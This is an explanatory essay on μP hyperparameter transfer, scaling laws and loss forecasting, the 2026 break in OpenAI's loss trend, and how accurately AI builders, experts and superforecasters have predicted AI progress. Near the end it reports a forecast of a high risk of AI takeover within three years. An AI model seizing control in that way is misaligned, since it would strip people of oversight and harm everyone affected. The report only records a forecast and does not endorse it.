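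In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model's loss on held-out text was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model they trained with OpenAI's original settings. The comparison was flawed because they had mistakenly given the model with OpenAI's settings a different form of attention, and had trained the other at higher precision after running into numerical problems. Their translation experiments are more convincing. Settings copied from a model a quarter as wide made training diverge under conventional scaling, but under μP they worked at least as well as settings tuned directly on the large model with the same amount of compute.

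### Where the settings stop transferring

Yang and colleagues reported several limits. Settings that keep a model from memorizing a small dataset don't transfer, because the right settings depend on the data as well as the model. The small model needs a width of about 256 and about 5,000 training steps. The best spread of starting weights carried over to wider models but not reliably to deeper ones. They couldn't explain why a small model would share a large one's best settings when the small model's loss is much worse.

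Lingle (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploration of μ-Transfer*, tested the method on transformers with up to 10 billion parameters. It worked in most cases but failed in some, including one where the normalization layers had learned scale factors, a common design.

Yang and colleagues had argued that μP should be the only parametrization that allows settings to transfer across widths. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* by training tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. All four parametrizations they tried allowed transfer, and the conventional one did better than μP once each layer had its own suitable learning rate.

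The explanation is also in doubt. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, report that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of a typical language model's training. After that, they find, weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters, keeps the updates in proportion. If they are right, an engineer who trusted the original theory and changed the weight decay could find that the learning rate no longer transfers, without knowing why. Engineers had similarly relied on batch normalization while being mistaken about why it worked.

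### Predicting the loss

Good settings at every size also make it possible to predict how well a large model will do. A common formula is

$$L = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation in a training run, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. Engineers find $a$, $b$ and $c$ by training a series of small models with the same method and fitting the curve to their final losses.

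Suppose $c$ is 1.7, $b$ is −0.05, and a small run ends with a loss of 2.7, which is 1.0 above the floor. Using 10,000 times as much computation multiplies that excess by $10{,}000^{-0.05} \approx 0.63$, so the predicted loss is 2.33. Over such a large extrapolation, even a small error in the exponent changes the forecast. If $b$ were really −0.06, the predicted loss would be 2.28.

OpenAI made a prediction of this kind for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the curve to models trained by the same method as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on held-out code from its own codebase. The prediction was very close. This success supports extending the curve to larger runs that use the same method, but it doesn't show that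 the curve would hold for a run with a different method.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the forecasts still have errors. The model whose loss Liang and the Marin team predicted in advance did better than they expected. Someone who wants to use the formula needs to know how large such errors usually are in both directions.

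Particular skills are harder to predict. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, after dividing most of them into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. On another test, models had to judge from the odds whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, which extending the curve would not have predicted.

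One reason is that steady improvement on each step of a task can produce a sudden improvement in the result. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes the whole task 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent. A forecaster who knows only the loss doesn't know how many steps a task takes or how the chance of getting each one right depends on the loss.

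Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collected published data on predicting task scores from loss in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. In others they rose suddenly, fell as models improved, or showed no trend, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the pattern completely. But loss is still informative about models' general ability. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks people's perception of models' performance in real use. Both can be true, because irregularities on separate tasks may partly cancel out when people judge a model as a whole.

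### A wrong rule that produced good models

A laboratory with more computing power $C$ can train a bigger model, train on more text, or do some of both. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that the best number of parameters $N$ grows as $C^{0.73}$, which leaves the number of tokens $D$ to grow as about $C^{0.27}$. But Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that both should grow as about $C^{0.5}$.

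| Increase in computation | Rule | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Kaplan | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | Hoffmann | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | Kaplan | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| 1,000 times | Hoffmann | 32 times | 32 times |

The two rules' recommendations differ noticeably after one tenfold increase, and the difference compounds with further increases. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the year of the first rule, having trained it on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on about the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested their rule by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla's training used about as much computation as Gopher's, and it did better on most tests.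 On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, it scored 67.5 percent against Gopher's 60.

Skilled engineers had followed the first rule and produced the best language models of their day, and nothing in those runs would have told them that the balance was wrong. One of the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted suggests why:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

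The loss formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues gives about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Gopher had four times too many parameters for its compute, but this raised its loss by less than 3 percent. To notice such a small increase, someone had to compare models with different balances of parameters and training data, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400.

They suspected that the 2020 rule was wrong because Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the schedule for lowering the learning rate to the length of each run. In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated both analyses in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that this mattered little. They traced the error to three other choices:

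1. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation done in the model's last layer.
2. They used the same warmup, the opening period in which the learning rate rises, for every run, and it was too long for small models.
3. They did not tune the optimizer's settings separately for each size of model.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to a related omission. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. A transformer with 4 layers, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 3.1 million parameters in its layers and 12.9 million in the table. Doubling both the width and the number of layers raises these counts to 25.2 million and 25.7 million. The count for the layers grows eightfold, but the total grows only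 about 3.2 times. Counting only the layers therefore makes the best model size appear to rise faster with computation than it does.

Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count would have made almost no difference for GPT-3, where the table holds less than half a percent of the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues were misled because they fitted their rule to small models and extended it to large ones. The optimizer's settings were also partly to blame, which shows that one craft rule can depend on another. If engineers choose learning rates badly at some sizes, they will draw the wrong conclusion about which size is best.

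Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their rule in three ways, and the one based on the formula above also needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed that its margins of error were implausibly narrow, because margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs. With better estimates, this method agreed with the other two, so the advice to grow models and data together still held.

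That advice also covers only how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. A company with many users pays each time someone uses the model, so it may save money by training a smaller model for longer. The K2-Horizon flagship was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio.

### The break in 2026

OpenAI's loss fell slowly for years, then began to fall fast. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Over nine months, the old rate gives a fall of 0.017 and the new rate a fall of 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The difference of 0.10 means that the model gives the right token a probability about 10 percent higher than it would have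 under the earlier trend.

The earlier line covers an uneven decline. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That single drop of 0.08 is about as large as the line's total decline from 2022 to early 2026. The loss fell quickly at first, then hardly at all until GPT-5.3, when, as Mowshowitz notes, pretraining began to improve again. The recent fall looks seven times as fast partly because the plateau before it was so long.

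A trend over time also differs from OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, in which loss depends on computation. If computation grows by the same factor each year, the formula implies that loss falls by less each year, because its excess over $c$ shrinks by a constant proportion. The break therefore means that either the growth of computation or the methods changed. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation in place of dates, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the loss starts at 0.90 and $b$ is −0.05. To lower it by 0.156 with the same methods, OpenAI would need about 45 times the computation if $c$ is zero, but more than two million times if $c$ is 0.6. A large increase in computing power could account for the fall only in the first case.

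The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the break came from a backlog of research at OpenAI. The company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had piled up, and then used computing power it had not been able to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but faults METR for leaving it out. The timing fits this explanation. If it is right, OpenAI's staff could have expected the break because they knew about the backlog, while outsiders had only the trend line. If so, the fall should also slow once the backlog runs out.

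Better methods might continue to speed up progress, and they can look less useful in small tests than they are in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses techniques that help little or even do harm in small runs but help more as computation grows. In his hypothetical example, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of $10^{25}$. A laboratory that fitted its scaling curve before adopting such a technique would predict too high a loss for its next large model.

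Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data, though Mowshowitz himself doubts that this explains the shape. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have adjusted for the change. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. That could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the plateau look flatter than it was. It would not explain the later fall unless the tokenizer changed again.

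The break also doesn't appear in every measure of progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note about why two broad capability measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. This is a hypothesis, published in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports. If they are right, even a perfect forecast of the loss would have predicted the models' capabilities poorly.

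### From practice to law

Builders found most of these regularities, and people without their skill could hardly have done so. Jakub Pachocki, who published OpenAI's figures, was one of Yang's coauthors. But skill alone was not enough. OpenAI's engineers trained GPT-3 without learning the right balance between parameters and data, because a single run has only one balance. Finding the right one took hundreds of runs with different balances, and then other researchers checking the analysis for mistakes. It is reasonable to ask builders who make general claims about future models for evidence of that sort. Those who have it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's loss, deserve more trust than their job titles alone would justify.

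It was usually harder to find out where a rule would stop working than to find the rule. Kaplan and colleagues could not see from small models that embeddings would make up a negligible share of the parameters in large ones. The people who built the early transformers on which μP worked well had no reason to ask what weight decay was contributing. All of these cases belong to normal design, since the models were still transformers trained to predict tokens, yet people mostly found the limits only by exceeding them.

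## The forecasting record of people who build AI systems

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but most public forecasts by AI builders are about what models will be able to do and when. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts from AI specialists and non-specialists, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare their accuracy.

### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on four benchmarks a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7 percent, and the best model scored 50.3 percent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, and the best score was 67.5 percent. Progress fell short of their forecast on only one benchmark, which measured image classifiers' resistance to tampering. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt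 wrote that he had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and that he thought the typical machine learning researcher expected slower progress than he did.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with other forecasters. In 2022 it asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in a relevant field, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting political events. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI.

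| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups thought every one of these results unlikely, but the specialists gave each of them two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

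$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3} \approx 65$$

The evidence that the specialists knew more is weaker than odds of 65 to 1, because language models improved faster than expected in general, which raised all four results together. It is closer to a single ratio between two and four.

The specialists may also simply have been optimistic about their own field. Experts on climate technology expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both fields expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon removal. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that individual forecasters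 in both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

People who follow AI closely can forecast its progress well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the forecasts of 421 people, of whom 73 percent reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7 percent. They also came very close on a benchmark of machine learning research tasks. However, they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by then, and it reached $30.4 billion. Respondents also gave ranges that they considered 80 percent likely to contain the revenue figure, but only 58 percent of those ranges did.

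METR's Ajeya Cotra came third in that contest, so people can forecast benchmarks very well without a career in training models. Epoch AI doesn't report whether respondents with experience in AI did better than those without it.

### LEAP and the results of 2026

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three waves. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Most of the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies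 did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts on its panel between August 18 and September 15, 2025. They estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. People had solved only one of the seven. The median estimate was 60 percent, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81 percent and another quarter said less than 30 percent.

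Less than a year later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it in November 2026.

The median expert was right that this would probably happen by 2040, but may have thought it very unlikely to happen so soon. Suppose the expert believed that the chance $h$ was the same in each of the 15.3 years left:

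$$1-(1-h)^{15.3} = 0.6, \qquad h \approx 0.06$$

On that assumption, the expert gave a solution within the first year about a 6 percent chance. An expert who expected AI to keep improving would have put less of the probability on the first year and more on later years.

Another survey question was about METR's measure of AI progress on software tasks. METR measures the length of tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had ended, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to both forecasts.

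By then, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. They predicted that a model would first reach eight hours in 2028, while experts predicted 2030. They also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) slightly earlier, in 2047 compared with 2050 for experts. LEAP defined AGI as outperforming nearly all professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI to surpass them at forecasting. They said 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI had probably caught up. That falls short of surpassing them, and the comparison relies on superforecasts from 2024. Most of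 the panel's other questions will not be resolved for years. In the ninth wave, for example, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

Surveys of machine learning researchers show how much a long-range forecast can depend on the wording of the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast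 date for occupations should therefore have been the same or earlier, but it was 69 years later.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap in the first round. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

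The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Some researchers named the year by which an event would have a 50 percent chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years for machines that could do every task, compared with 34 years for the second group's.

Inconsistent answers are evidence against the idea that these researchers share stable knowledge about the future. Someone who knows how far Turin is from Milan will give equivalent answers in miles and in kilometers. If rewording a question changes the forecast date by decades, people are probably working out an answer on the spot, and the wording affects which considerations come to mind.

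One reply is that researchers rarely think about such questions and may have misread them. Grace and colleagues suggest that "occupations" may have made people think of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be possible. People who answered about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons and other particular workers. The statistical analysis may have added to the problem. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must use judgment both to fit a curve to each person's three answers and to combine the curves. The year 2116 was 93 years away, while the longest period in one version of the question was usually 50 years.

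This reply is fair to the researchers, who may know a great deal about the systems they work on. But it also implies that long-range forecasting is unfamiliar to them, so their skill in research gives little support to the dates they forecast.

The forecasts also shifted unevenly. The predicted date by which AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Researchers who had understood where the technology was going should have needed a smaller revision, although a large one can be a sensible response to news, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, has since published another round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

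Some of the 2023 forecasts have already failed. The researchers expected AI to take 27 years to become able to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, and it took three. Grace and colleagues also asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common kind of answer was computer and mathematical work, the respondents' own field.

### Comparisons by experience and employer

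None of these studies isolates skill at training models. The specialists in the 2022 tournament included few AI specialists of any kind, and only five of them answered its question about AGI. LEAP has more, but just 20 of its experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The average forecast of those 20 would have to differ from that of the other 319 by almost half a standard deviation before we could distinguish the difference from chance. Employees of leading laboratories also made up 18 percent of the people Murphy and colleagues invited, but only 8 percent of those who responded.

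Researchers have found that some groups make different forecasts from others, but these differences don't measure skill. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three conferences. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it. People who already expect human-level AI soon are more likely to attend such a conference, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of experience.

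A proper test would compare people at the same laboratory who see the same unpublished results, only some of whom have carried out large training runs. It would score their forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or two. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The closest available comparison concerns company leaders. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when the leaders predicted something within six months, the reasonable expectation was six to 18 months.

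That is a good record, but leaders see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, and many no longer train models themselves. They also made their forecasts when progress was faster than most people expected, and at such times anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look like a good forecaster.

### Hinton, Sutskever, Amodei and LeCun

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 of them, 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken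 too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton was right that neural networks would become good at reading medical images. But his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on matters in which he had no special experience: what else radiologists do, how hospitals adopt software, and whether cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them.

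Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, ended a 2014 conference talk by saying that if you train a very big neural network on a big dataset, "success is guaranteed." The prediction now looks farsighted, since the largest networks of the time were tiny by today's standards. But he named no task, size or date, so almost any later success would have fit it.

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," because computing power was growing while the supply of text was not. He gave no date, and the words "as we know it" make the prediction hard to refute. But anyone who took it to mean that pretraining would soon stop producing large gains would have been wrong about 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster.

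Dario Amodei, another early believer in scaling, was a coauthor of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now leads Anthropic. His confidence in scaling rested partly on published measurements. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Six months later AI was not writing 90 percent of the code across the software industry, though Amodei said it was at Anthropic, the company he knew best. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

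In January 2022, Yann LeCun said that language models could not learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Anybody can see this, but he believed that no text explains it, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never gonna learn about this." By 2023, OpenAI's models, including GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, correctly answered questions about such situations.

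In March 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical argument that language models which write one token after another are doomed. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, the formula gives a 1,000-token answer a 37 percent chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer a chance of about one in 22,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice an error and go back to fix it, which is partly why longer answers improved their results on hard problems. LeCun's broader claim, that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, remains open.

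These four are famous partly because their forecasts turned out strikingly right or wrong, which makes them a poor sample. If 200 builders each make a bold forecast that has a 5 percent chance of coming true, about ten will be right, and people will remember those ten as visionaries. The success of scaling also helped decide who became prominent. Researchers who bet on it in the 2010s now lead large laboratories, while those who bet on other methods rarely appear in the news. Most of today's leaders would therefore have foreseen scaling even if builders in general forecast poorly.

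### The argument from disagreement

Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and LeCun had earlier worked in Hinton's group in Toronto. Hinton now thinks that superintelligence is closer than people expected, while LeCun has long argued that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. Since two people so skilled at building neural networks disagree this widely, that skill alone does not determine a person's forecast.

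Disagreement also limits how much a listener can gain by trusting a builder, whoever turns out to be right. Suppose several builders give an event probabilities with an average of $\bar p$, and let $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average squared error of their forecasts is

$$(\bar p - o)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

If half of AI builders give an event a 90 percent chance and the other half give it 10 percent, their average forecast is 50 percent and the variance is 0.16. Their average squared error is $0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41$, whether or not the event happens. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent would have a squared error of 0.25, so a listener who relies on a randomly chosen builder can expect to do worse than someone with no information.

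Disagreement among experts is large, though not always this extreme. Across the LEAP questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51 percent of the total variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

Builders may disagree because some interpret the same experience better than others. Doctors also disagree about difficult cases, and this doesn't show that medical skill is useless for diagnosis. Hinton and LeCun also have different experience from someone who has spent the past five years running large training runs, so "comparable skill" may be too coarse a description.

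The reply could well be true. But if two people are equally skilled at training and only one can draw the right conclusions from it, that person's forecast is good because of the ability to draw conclusions. A listener then needs a way to recognize this ability other than a record of successful training runs.

A record of accurate forecasts might help us decide whose views of future AI systems to trust, but it hasn't yet done so for the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-range risks. In the survey of 2025 forecasts, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. So the most accurate short-range forecasters don't share a view of the more distant future that the rest of us could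 adopt.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how far specialists and superforecasters differ in general.

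### Forecasts that are still open

Several prominent builders made short-range forecasts in late 2026. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His cofounder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported in November. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, told a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," Forbes Australia reported the same month. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

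All of these forecasts are unresolved, and some will be hard to score even after their dates pass. Christiano gave no number for "high", so three years without a takeover would not show that he was wrong. Hassabis and Legg have worked together since 2010, so their forecasts are not independent.

Legg's forecast will be the easiest to check, and he has long held a similar view. In 2011, before anyone had trained a large language model, he wrote that his estimate for human-level AI had a mean of 2028. He based it largely on the growth of computing power, which anyone could have extrapolated. If he is right, that will be better evidence for his method than for the value of experience with large training runs, which he did not yet have.
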